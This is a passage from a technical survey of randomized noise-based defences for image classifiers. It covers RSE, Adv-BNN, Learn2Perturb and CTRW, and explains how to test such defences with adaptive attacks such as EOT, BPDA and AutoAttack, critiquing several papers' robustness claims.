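The penalty also pulls the means towards zero, like a weight decay of $\alpha/(N s_0^2)$. With the CIFAR-10 settings this is 0.008, which is 80 times the weight decay Jeddi and colleagues used for their own networks (0.0001). They found that Adv-BNN's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 65.8% on ResNet-20 to 82.2% on an 18-layer network with 41 times as many weights, and concluded that the Bayesian approach needs careful design for each architecture. The strong pull on the means may be part of the problem, but they did not test this.

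### Other ways to keep learned noise alive

A designer can reward noise directly, as the KL penalty does through its logarithm, or set a minimum noise level. Jeddi and colleagues' Learn2Perturb does both, using a square-root reward and a preset minimum. As the noise level $\sigma$ approaches zero, the gradient of this reward grows without limit, though more slowly than the logarithm's gradient, $1/\sigma$.

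Jeddi and colleagues trained for 350 epochs, or passes through the training images, and switched the noise on after the first 20. They set the reward's weight $\gamma$ to 0.0001. Their printed formula for $\tau$, the growing number that weakens the reward, divides by zero one epoch after the noise starts. If they meant the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ counted from the first noisy epoch, $\tau$ reaches about 6.4 by the end of training. At constant curvature, the balance point would fall to about 29% of its initial value. The sum has no upper limit, so with endless training the noise would shrink to its preset minimum. In their experiments, however, the average noise strength rose and then levelled off.

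Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add noise at only one point, just before the final layer, and train without adversarial images. If $f(x)$ is the vector of features that reaches this layer, the score of class $i$ is

$$w_i^\top\big(f(x) + z\big) + b_i, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ lets the noise in different features be correlated. Training learns a triangular matrix $L$ with $\Sigma = L L^\top$, which guarantees a valid covariance. The loss is

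$$L_C - \sum_i \ln\big(w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i\big) + \text{a penalty on large weights},$$

where $L_C$ is the classification loss and $w_i^\top \Sigma w_i$ is the variance that the noise gives to the score of class $i$. The logarithm again makes vanishing noise infinitely expensive. The weight penalty is necessary because the reward would otherwise grow if the network simply enlarged $w_i$.

The reward comes from a theorem about two classes. Suppose an attack can move the noise-free score by at most $\Delta$. The noisy score is Gaussian with variance $w^\top \Sigma w$, and the normal cumulative distribution function has a slope of at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the attack can raise the probability of a mistake by at most

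$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

More noise shrinks this gap, but the error rate can still be high. If the correct class leads by 2, $\Delta = 3$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the classifier is wrong 42% of the time without an attack and 54% of the time under one, a gap of only 12 percentage points. Only the classification loss penalises such a result.

In the two-class case, we can put a lower bound on the noise this balance leaves. The curvature of cross-entropy in the lead never exceeds 1/4, so each unit of variance $v$ adds at most 1/8 to the average loss, while the reward for variance has slope $1/v$. If the weight penalty is negligible, the variance must therefore reach at least 8, a standard deviation of at least 2.8 in the lead. Yet clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.2% with a single draw per prediction, compared with 93.3% for the undefended network.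 The features must therefore produce leads that are large compared with the noise on most images, which looks like the same escape that RSE leaves open in its inner layers.

Correlated noise makes the reward much easier to increase. If a weight vector has 32 equal entries and the total variance of the noise is fixed, noise pointing along the vector gives the score 32 times the variance that independent noise in each feature could give. Weight-covariance alignment therefore moves noise towards the directions that affect the scores most, whereas in Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb the classification loss moves noise away from them.

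With more than two classes, noise can increase the reward without changing any prediction. If the noise raises or lowers every class score by the same amount, every $w_i^\top \Sigma w_i$ increases but the classification loss stays the same. The theorem covers only two classes and does not rule this out. A designer can check for it by measuring how much the differences between class scores vary from draw to draw.

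Eustratiadis and colleagues call their method "hyperparameter free", but they chose the learning rate and the strength of the weight penalty by grid search on held-out images. The penalty limits the size of both the final weights and the noise, so the noise level again depends partly on a hand-set number.

Constrained trainable random weights (CTRW), from Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, relies on a limit instead of a reward. One layer of the network multiplies each incoming number by a random weight with a trained mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$. After each update the program checks whether

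$$\sum_i \sigma_i \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon' - \sum_i \mu_i}{a \sum_i |W_i|},$$

where $W$ is one draw of the weights, $\epsilon'$ is close to zero and $a$ is a negative number that the designer chooses. If the sum is too small, the program raises the spreads by the average shortfall. The right-hand side is usually below $1/|a|$, so choosing $a$ closer to zero forces more noise into the layer. An upper limit is meant to protect clean accuracy.

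Ma and colleagues derived the lower limit with the aim that two draws of the weights should give dissimilar gradients. Their guarantee is weak. The cosine similarity between two draws falls below a small threshold with probability at least $\Phi(a)$, which is less than one half for any negative $a$, and they acknowledge that this looks like low confidence. Both draws share the same means, so they tend to point in similar directions. If every mean is 1 and every spread is $\sigma$, the cosine is about $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, or 0.92 at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$. Even at $\sigma = 1$, an attacker who averaged ten gradients would get a cosine of about 0.95 with the average over all draws, provided the rest of the network treats all draws alike.

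In CTRW's ablation, little of the gain came from learning the spread of the noise. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, CTRW added 17.3 percentage points to accuracy under PGD. A version with a fixed spread added 15.6 points, and one that learned the spread without the limits added 2.4. The published attack procedure fits each image to a single random draw, so all three gains are probably larger than they would be against an attack that averages over many draws.

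The unconstrained version also suggests that adversarial training alone does not stop the noise's spread from shrinking. CTRW's training attacks the network under one draw and updates it under another, which should favour noise that weakens the attack, yet the gain without the limits was small.

More recently, Dhar, Xia and colleagues returned to setting the noise by hand in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). They replace each convolution with three parallel branches. The network learns during training how to mix the branches in each channel, but it cannot avoid the noise by choosing one branch, because all three contain it. The method also adds Gaussian noise to the image, with a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5. Their argument is not enough to support their claim of provable robustness. They show that each layer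 stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and claim the same limit for any stack of such layers, but two layers could stretch distances by a factor of 4 and ten by a factor of 1,024.

### What learning the noise costs

| Method | Numbers trained for the noise | Adversarial training | Forward and backward passes per training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | None | No | 1 |
| Adv-BNN | One spread per weight | Yes, 10 steps | 11 |
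| Learn2Perturb | One strength per number in each noisy layer's output | Yes, 7 steps | At least 9 |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 528 with 32 features | No | 1 |
| CTRW | A mean and a spread per random weight, in one layer | Yes | Attack steps plus 1 |

Most of the extra training time comes from the adversarial images. Liu, Li and colleagues report that Adv-BNN takes little longer than ordinary adversarial training, and training RSE on adversarial images would take about as long. With weight-covariance alignment, learned noise can take as little time to train as RSE.

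Adv-BNN needs twice the storage for its parameters. The thirteen convolutions of VGG16 have about 14.7 million weights, so the Bayesian version trains about 29.4 million numbers, while RSE adds none. Each Adv-BNN draw also needs 14.7 million random values, compared with about 185,000 per image for RSE. But Adv-BNN can use one draw for a whole batch, while RSE needs about 24 million values for a batch of 128 images.

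Learn2Perturb's overhead depends on the size of the feature maps rather than the number of weights. Jeddi and colleagues reduced it in their residual networks by adding noise only at the end of each block. With this design, ResNet-20 needs about 86,000 noise strengths for CIFAR-10 images, nearly a third as many as its 269,722 weights. The 18-layer network needs about 246,000, which is only 2% as many as its weights. Doubling the height and width of the images would quadruple the number of noise strengths in both networks.

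Liu, Li and colleagues found that 10 to 20 draws were enough for Adv-BNN at prediction time, similar to the about ten at which RSE's clean accuracy levels off. Weight-covariance alignment uses one draw by default, and Eustratiadis and colleagues found that averaging the scores from ten draws made it slightly less robust.

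## How to attack a randomized classifier in a test

A weak attack makes almost any noisy network look robust, so a robust accuracy figure means little without a description of the attack used. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, yet the team substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence using known techniques. They concluded that no automatic attack can replace tuning by hand for each defence. The steps below are therefore the minimum for testing a network with fixed or learned noise, and a defence that survives them may still fall to an attack designed for it.

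### Stating the prediction rule

The tester first records how the network combines noisy passes into one answer, including the number of draws, whether the network averages probabilities or counts votes, and whether every image gets its own noise. RSE averages probabilities, using 50 draws in its main experiments. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), instead took a majority vote over 500 passes.

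The rule matters because voting makes the most likely answer even more likely. If each noisy pass on an attacked image is right 45% of the time and otherwise picks the same wrong class, a vote over 500 passes is right only about 1% of the time.

The tester should also state what the percentages measure. Gao and colleagues report the attack's success rate on images the network classified correctly before the attack. If clean accuracy is 80% and the attack succeeds on 90% of the correctly classified images, robust accuracy is 8%. This conversion works only for untargeted attacks, which succeed when the network outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only when the network outputs one particular wrong class, so the network may still be wrong when the attack fails.

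### Choosing what to maximise

An attack on an ordinary network raises the loss on a single prediction. With a randomized classifier, the attacker can raise the expected loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[-\log q_y(x', r)\big],$$

or the loss of the averaged prediction,

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_r\big[q_y(x', r)\big].$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $q_y$ is the probability of the correct class, as before. By Jensen's inequality, the expected loss is at least as large as the loss of the averaged prediction, but the two losses can rank attack images differently.

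Suppose there are two classes and three equally likely draws of the noise. On image A, the correct class gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001. On image B, it gets 0.4 every time. The expected loss is 3.14 for A and 0.92 for B, so an attack that maximizes the expected loss would choose A. But a network that averages its probabilities over the draws gives the correct class 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, so it misclassifies only B. The loss of the averaged prediction is 0.51 for A and 0.92 for B, so an attack that maximizes this loss would choose B.

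Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations had used losses without this property. For a network that averages probabilities, one consistent choice is

$$\max_{c \neq y} \mathbb{E}_r\big[q_c(x', r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_r\big[q_y(x', r)\big],$$

which is positive exactly when the averaged prediction is wrong. If the network votes or uses one draw, the attacker cares about the share of draws that go wrong. That share has no useful gradient, since it changes in jumps. A reasonable substitute is the C&W function, averaged over draws. It falls to zero on any draw where a wrong class is already ahead, so the attack spends its effort on the remaining draws.

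The name EOT covers both kinds of objective. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and Tramèr and colleagues define it as averaging the classifier's outputs and differentiating the average, whereas Gao and colleagues average the gradients of the loss. If draw $j$ gives the correct class probability $q_j$ and the loss gradient $g_j$, the two versions follow

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m g_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_j q_j\, g_j}{\sum_j q_j}.$$

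The right-hand formula, for the averaged prediction, gives almost no weight to draws on which the attack already succeeds. The two formulas are identical when $m = 1$, so the choice matters only when the attack averages several draws at each step.

### Averaging the gradient over draws

To attack the expected loss, PGD with EOT repeats the following update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y; r_j)\Big)\Big).$$

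At each step, the program draws $m$ new sets of noise, computes a gradient for each, averages the gradients, and takes the sign of the average. If it reused the same draws at every step, the attack could fit those draws and fail on others.

PGD under the largest-change limit uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose that, across draws, one pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the gradient is roughly Gaussian, the average of $m$ draws has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.2\sqrt{m})$:

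| Draws averaged | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

A single draw does only slightly better than chance on this pixel. But an image has thousands of pixels, and a small advantage on each can still raise the loss. If the mean were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the attack would need 100 times as many draws for the same reliability.

Gaussian noise layers need no further preparation, since the gradient passes through an addition unchanged. Some transformations in BaRT, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. For such transformations, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real transformation on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the transformation barely changes the image, the approximation can be the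 identity function. Using the approximation on both passes works much worse or not at all. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, and it also needs EOT if the transformation is random.

For some networks, the attacker can avoid sampling the noise. Arous and colleagues approximate the noisy values in each layer as Gaussian, carry their means and variances through to the output, and follow the gradient of the resulting formula. They tried one-step attacks on an MNIST network with noise in its first layer. At a noise strength of 0.6, the network was almost as vulnerable as one without protection. The method depends on how accurate the Gaussian approximation is, and they did not test it with repeated steps or on a harder dataset.

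### Raising steps and draws until accuracy stops falling

An attack with $k$ steps and $m$ draws per step computes $k \times m$ gradients per image, and restarts multiply this number. A graphics processor can compute the draws within a step in parallel, but the steps must run one after another.

The tester can start at 100 steps and 20 draws, double the steps until accuracy levels off, then double the draws and check the steps again. Step size needs a separate search, because a size that suits 100 steps may be too large for 1,000. A change in accuracy counts only if it exceeds the sampling error. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 1.6 points with 1,000. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the attack needed to converge.

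Stopping too early is especially misleading when a designer compares noise strengths. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) attacked three randomized defences on 100 ImageNet images, using EOT, BPDA or both. One was a version of region-based classification, which adds uniform random noise of up to $\delta$ to each pixel. When $\delta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of steps needed to give the target class an average probability of 0.6 rose from about 35 to 100. The team's own defence, Randomized Squeezing, adds the same noise and then reduces the number of colour levels. For this defence, the same increase in $\delta$ raised the number of steps from about 45 to 140.

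A test that stopped at 50 steps would have shown a large benefit from the stronger noise. With enough steps, the attacks defeated all three defences, although the extra noise meant that they needed more computation and had to change the images more. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this could matter where an attacker has little time or can make only very small changes. Anyone testing that claim should state the time limit or the limit on the change, since an arbitrary number of steps would represent neither.

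### Scoring the finished images on fresh draws

After the attack ends, the tester runs the network on the attacked images with new noise. Sharad and colleagues formalise this as a game between an attacker and a classifier. The attacker may study the classifier freely but submits only one altered version of each image. The classifier runs once on each submission with new random values, and the attacker's score is the share of submissions that fool it. This score measures accuracy on a single noise draw. To measure accuracy after averaging, the tester applies the full prediction rule to each submission.

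Many attack programs check the prediction after every step and stop at the first mistake. This works for a deterministic network, which will repeat the mistake on the same input, but not for a randomized one. Suppose a randomized network classifies an image correctly on 95% of passes and the attack never lowers that rate. Over 100 checks of one pass each, the chance of at least one mistake is still 99.4%, so the program would almost certainly record a success.

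Stopping the attack at its first success can also make the defence look better than it is. The image it has found may fool the network on only a few draws of the noise, and further steps could have produced one that fools it almost every time, so the attack should run to the end. If the program keeps the best candidate, it should choose it by average loss over a separate set of draws and then score it on new ones.

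### Restarts, transfer and attacks without gradients

PGD can get stuck, so testers usually run it from several random starting points within the permitted change. With a deterministic network, they count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every restart. Applying this rule to a randomized network, with one noise draw per restart, would penalise it for chance mistakes. If the network has a 95% chance of classifying an image correctly after each of five restarts, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. To avoid this, the tester can score only the restart with the highest average loss.

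In a transfer attack, the tester builds adversarial images on another network and submits them to the target. Good choices for this other network include the target with its noise switched off and a separately trained copy of the target. Transfer attacks do not depend on the target's gradients, so they can do better than a direct attack, as they did against Dhillon and colleagues' pruned network.

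Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks can work better than gradient descent when the loss is hard to differentiate. The noise also makes each output unreliable, so the attacker may need to average several outputs to tell whether a change to the input has helped.

Many recent papers use AutoAttack, a set of attacks by Croce and Hein with fixed settings. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes its two versions. The standard version combines two forms of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and the gradient-free Square Attack. The version for randomized networks, AutoAttack-rand, uses only PGD, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a loss based on differences between raw class scores. Habibi and colleagues average each gradient over 20 draws.

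At preset checkpoints, AutoAttack's version of PGD halves its step size if fewer than about 75% of recent steps raised the loss, then continues from the image with the highest loss so far. If noise causes most of the change in loss from one step to the next, only about half the steps will seem to raise it, so the step size will shrink even when larger steps would still help. The chosen image may also have a high loss only because of the noise drawn when it was measured. The preset settings make results easier to compare, but AutoAttack-rand does not replace a search over steps and draws, and it includes neither a transfer attack nor a gradient-free one.

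### Breaking random defences without averaging

Researchers have often treated EOT as necessary against randomized defences. Gao and colleagues checked this by repeating successful attacks on five published defences with only one gradient per step. They used the original attack code and changed only the number of steps, the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and the number of draws. The five defences included k-winners-take-all, which keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, and Roth and colleagues' odds test, which uses statistics to detect adversarial examples.

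| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Gradients | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success | Learning rate, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% | 0.1 → 0.001 |
| Resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon and colleagues) | 500 × 10 | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% | 0.1 → 0.1 |
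| K-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% | 0.01 → 0.1/255 |
| Odds test | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% | 0.2/255 → 0.1/255 |

Gao and colleagues say that EOT is unnecessary here as long as the standard attack takes more, smaller steps. Their table supports the conclusion that explicit averaging was mostly unnecessary, but only the last two attacks took both more and smaller steps. The attack on stochastic activation pruning worked with one draw instead of ten and no other change, and the attack on resizing and padding took fewer steps than the original. The noise in these two defences was evidently so weak that a single draw gave a good enough gradient. K-winners-take-all is deterministic, but its outputs jump when an image changes slightly, so averaging presumably helped by smoothing out those jumps.

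A standard iterative attack can succeed without EOT because it partly averages out the noise over its steps. Each step uses a new noise draw, so the random errors in the gradients partly cancel over many steps, while the direction the gradients share accumulates.

The pixel with a mean gradient of 0.2 shows how step size affects this. Suppose the limit is 8/255 and the mean gradient stays constant throughout the attack. With one draw per step, the pixel moves in the correct direction with probability $p = 0.58$ and in the wrong direction otherwise. It moves back and forth between the two limits but spends more time near the correct one. In the long run, each position is $p/(1-p) \approx 1.38$ times as likely as the position one step further from the correct limit.

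With steps of 2/255, the pixel ends up on average only 47% of the way to the limit. Steps of 0.25/255 raise this to 92%, because a wrong step moves the pixel back much less, but the attack then needs about 200 steps. An attack that averages 25 draws at each step can keep the step size of 2/255 and reach 94% in about six steps, or roughly 150 gradients. In this example, the two approaches therefore need about the same amount of computation.

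With a mean gradient of 0.02, both attacks need about 100 times as many gradients for similar results. The single-draw attack needs about 23,000 sequential steps, while the averaging attack still needs only about six, each using 2,500 draws that can be computed in parallel. Explicit averaging therefore helps most when the noise is strong compared with the mean gradient or when the number of steps is limited.

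Gao and colleagues' other experiments fit this. In one, they attacked a defence that rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradients per image, an untargeted attack succeeded on every image, whether it used 50 steps with one random draw per step or ten steps with five. In another, they attacked ImageNet networks that added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the input. With 1,000 gradients per image, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time using 100 steps with ten draws per step, and 34.8% of the time using 1,000 steps with one.

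They recommend tuning a standard attack before trying more complicated ones, partly because this shows how weak an attacker can be and still break the defence. They add that their results are no reason to drop EOT from strong evaluations. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but a tester who wants to show that it works should try several combinations of steps and draws.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

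*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* divides obfuscated gradients into three kinds by cause. Shattered gradients come from operations without a useful derivative, stochastic gradients come from randomness at prediction time, and vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep or repeated computation. Seven of the nine defences that the paper examined relied on at least one of these. It lists five signs that an attack's gradients may be failing:

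- One-step attacks such as FGSM succeed more often than iterative attacks. An iterative attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, even though the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success. An attacker who may change every pixel freely could replace the image with one from another class.
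- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. The paper suggests trying 100,000 or more points within the permitted change.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

If a randomized network misclassifies an unmodified image on 1% of passes, testing 100,000 random nearby points once each will produce about 1,000 mistakes, even if none of those points is worse than the original. The tester should rerun the most promising points on fresh draws before treating them as adversarial examples. The tester should also compare attacks under the same prediction rule, because testing one on a single draw and another on a 50-draw average would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of averaging.

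Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence is robust, and Popovic and colleagues give PNI as a counterexample. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warns that the checks may not catch every case of masking. Each check compares one attack with another, or with itself under a different limit, so the results can look normal when all the attacks share a weakness. For example, PGD with one draw may beat FGSM with one draw, succeed more often as the limit rises and reach 100% without a limit, but still be much weaker than PGD with 100 draws.

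### Reading a recent claim

A September 2026 paper by Habibi and colleagues reports high robust accuracy for a randomized network trained without adversarial examples. The method, called oscillatory predictive learning, uses a network of small groups of numbers called oscillators. These start each prediction at random values and influence one another over several rounds of updates. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

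On CIFAR-10, the network has 86.81% clean accuracy. Its accuracy is 76.10% under PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, 100 steps, five draws per step and five restarts, which takes 2,500 gradients per image. AutoAttack-rand with 20 draws gives a similar 76.63%, averaged over five separately trained networks with a standard deviation of 0.76.

The attack that Habibi and colleagues ran averages over five draws. Accuracy under it falls from 79.80% at 10 steps to 77.90% at 20, 76.51% at 50 and 76.10% at 100, so with five draws it has almost levelled off by 100 steps. They also ran Square Attack, which left accuracy at 81.81%. They take this as a good sign because a gradient-free attack should do worse than one with useful gradients.

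Habibi and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, using PGD to make adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50. It reduced accuracy to 70.59%, lower than either white-box result, which is one of the five warning signs. They acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack may reduce accuracy further, but their headline figure is still 76.63%. An image that any permitted attack can fool is not robust, so their results show that robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%. They claim to beat DiffPure by 5.34 percentage points, but 70.6% is below the 71.29% they list for it. A fair comparison would also use the transfer attack on DiffPure.

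Without predictive pretraining, the same oscillatory network does not show this warning sign. It scored 64.98% under the white-box AutoAttack-rand and 67.05% under the transfer attack. Pretraining added 11.65 points against the white-box attack but only 3.54 against the transfer attack. It may have made the network's gradients less useful to an attacker, which would account for part of the larger gain.

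Several further checks would make the claim more persuasive:

- Combine all the attacks image by image. The result could be well below 70.59% if the white-box and transfer attacks fool different images.
- Start the white-box attack from the transferred images. Some of them already fool the network, and further steps may improve the others.
- Run 1,000 steps with 5, 20 and 100 draws at several step sizes. The published sweep varies only the number of steps, and only at five draws.
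- State the prediction rule and score the finished images on fresh draws. The settings list an ensemble size of 1, which suggests one random start per prediction, but the paper should say how it scores an image after five restarts.
- Transfer attacks from more similar networks. Habibi and colleagues found that using four numbers per oscillator instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Adversarial images that fool this larger version could be tried on the robust one, as could images made on separately trained copies.
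- Raise the limit well beyond 8/255 and check that accuracy falls to zero.
- Attack a version with fixed starting values using the full standard AutoAttack. This would remove the randomness from the test, although the repeated updates could still weaken the gradients.

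## Fixed noise and learned stochastic weights under adaptive attack

The papers that introduced RSE, PNI and Adv-BNN each reported a large gain in robust accuracy. When other researchers later attacked these defences with gradients averaged over many random draws (EOT), PNI and Adv-BNN lost most of that gain. RSE also lost accuracy, but the evidence for it is more limited because most of the results exist only as plots.

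### RSE under C&W and averaged PGD

Liu and colleagues tested VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with the C&W attack at five values of its constant $c$, where a larger $c$ means a stronger attack. For each prediction, RSE averaged over 50 noise draws.

| Value of $c$ | No defence | Adversarial training with FGSM | Defensive distillation | Noise in training only, with bounded activations | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
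| 0.01 | 30.38% | 27.00% | 49.88% | 75.06% | 90.00% |
| 0.03 | 8.93% | 9.81% | 17.69% | 47.93% | 86.06% |
| 0.06 | 5.06% | 4.13% | 4.56% | 30.94% | 79.44% |
| 0.1 | 3.56% | 3.69% | 3.13% | 20.69% | 67.19% |
| 0.2 | 2.19% | 1.44% | 1.44% | 13.50% | 34.75% |

Adversarial training with FGSM is a weak baseline here because it used perturbation limits between 0.1 and 0.3, at least three times the common 8/255. Liu and colleagues also tried adversarial training with PGD, which did slightly better than RSE against the C&W attack.

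The attacker in these tests knows about the noise. Liu and colleagues changed the attack's objective to account for it, following a method for attacking ensembles. The main text of their paper does not give the number of noise draws per attack step.

They also ran the attack at fixed values of $c$ instead of searching for the smallest change that fools the network, which makes the table harder to interpret. Suppose the correct class leads by $m$ in raw score, and the lead falls by $s$ for every unit of Euclidean distance that the attacker moves the image. The decision boundary is then at a distance $D = m/s$. Until the image reaches the boundary, moving it by $t$ costs the attacker $t^2 + c(m - st)$, which is lowest at $t = cs/2$. The attack therefore succeeds only if

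$$c \ge \frac{2D}{s}.$$

Suppose two networks both have boundaries 0.2 away, but one has $s = 20$ and the other has $s = 2$. The attack succeeds on the first once $c$ reaches 0.02, but needs $c = 0.2$ for the second. At $c = 0.1$, it stops halfway to the second network's boundary, so only the network with the flatter scores looks robust, although a change of the same size fools both. Training with noise penalises steep scores, so some of RSE's lead in the table may come from this effect.

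Liu and colleagues also compared the networks at equal average distortion. When C&W changed the images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.21, it fooled the undefended network more than 99% of the time and RSE only about 20% of the time. This comparison depends less on the scale of the scores. But 0.21 is an average rather than a limit, and the attack may have stopped early on some images where a larger change would have succeeded.

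Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked RSE with 40-step PGD on a ResNet-20 with 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging each gradient over ten noise draws (EOT) lowered accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had less and less effect. They conclude that RSE's randomness obscures its gradients and that EOT only partly recovers them.

The levelling off could also occur because the averaged gradient is already close to the true average. Suppose the squared length of the average gradient is a fifth of the mean squared length of single-draw gradients. Averaging ten draws then gives a cosine of about 0.85 with the true average, and fifty draws give about 0.96, so further averaging would improve the estimate little. In that case, the remaining accuracy would reflect real robustness, at least against attacks that follow the average gradient.

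Transfer attacks could help distinguish the two explanations. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adversarial images made on an ordinary network did not transfer to RSE. A copy of the RSE network with its noise switched off would be a better source of these images because it has the same weights.

### Noise on the input alone

Adding noise only to the input of an ordinary network, without retraining it, gives much less protection. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked such networks on CIFAR-10 with a version of C&W that repeatedly checks its images against the noise. With enough checks, the attack drove accuracy to zero, even when the defence chose the most frequent answer over many noisy passes.

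Keeping the type of noise secret would have given little protection. On a ResNet-18 with Gaussian input noise, adversarial images made against Gaussian noise left 51.5% accuracy, while those made against Laplace noise left only 23.8%. This is probably because Laplace noise of the same scale has a larger standard deviation, so the attack has to move the images further before they fool the network reliably. The C&W attack had no fixed limit on how far it could move an image, so these figures cannot be converted into robust accuracy at a set distance.

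### Adv-BNN and its retest

Adv-BNN learns a Gaussian distribution for every weight and trains on adversarial images. Liu, Li and colleagues compared it with an adversarially trained ordinary network, using a 20-step PGD attack with one new draw of the weights at each step. The table gives the limits on the largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.035 is slightly more than 8/255.

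| Dataset and network | No attack | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 68.7% | 45.4% | 26.9% | 18.6% |
| STL-10, adversarial training | 63.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| STL-10, Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 51.8% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 21.1% |

On the 143-class subset of ImageNet, Adv-BNN scored 39.3% at a limit of 0.01, compared with 23.0% for adversarial training. At 0.02 the figures were 24.6% and 7.5%.

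Liu, Li and colleagues' main claim is an accuracy gain of 14 percentage points over both adversarial training and RSE on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 0.035. They give RSE's results only in a plot, but the claim implies that RSE scored around 31%, about the same as adversarial training.

To check whether 20 attack steps were enough, they also tried 1,000. Accuracy changed little, and they concluded that an attacker gains almost nothing from more effort. But a one-draw attack with a fixed step size can level off early, because its noisy steps keep moving each pixel back and forth.

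In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) attacked the released STL-10 models. He first reproduced the published figures with 150 steps, computing each gradient from one draw of the weights. He then averaged each gradient over several draws, but does not state how many. Using more than 150 steps made no further difference. He averaged each prediction over 40 draws.

| Network (STL-10) | No attack | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
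|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned adversarial training, no noise | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The network without noise has the same gradient on every pass, so averaging would not change its results.

On STL-10, Adv-BNN's published advantage over an ordinary network with adversarial training was 10.2 points at a perturbation size of 0.035. The better attack removed 7.3 of these points, and Zimmermann removed another 3.2 by tuning the ordinary network's adversarial training, which left Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At a perturbation size of 0.07, an advantage of 14.1 points became a deficit of 2.2.

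However, tuning cut the ordinary network's clean accuracy from 63.2% to 53.9%, while Adv-BNN's was 59.9%. Adv-BNN was therefore six points more accurate than the tuned network on unmodified images and about as robust at 0.035. Compared with the untuned network, its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower and its robust accuracy 2.9 points higher. Random weights may have slightly improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but one training run per setting is not enough to tell.

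The third network in the table is a fairer comparison, because its clean accuracy is within a point of the tuned network's. Training against the averaged attack put it ahead by 0.6 points at 0.035 and 2.6 points at 0.07. With 8,000 test images, the lead at 0.07 is much larger than sampling error, but differences between training runs and settings could explain it. Zimmermann suggests that the advantage may come only from the choice of settings.

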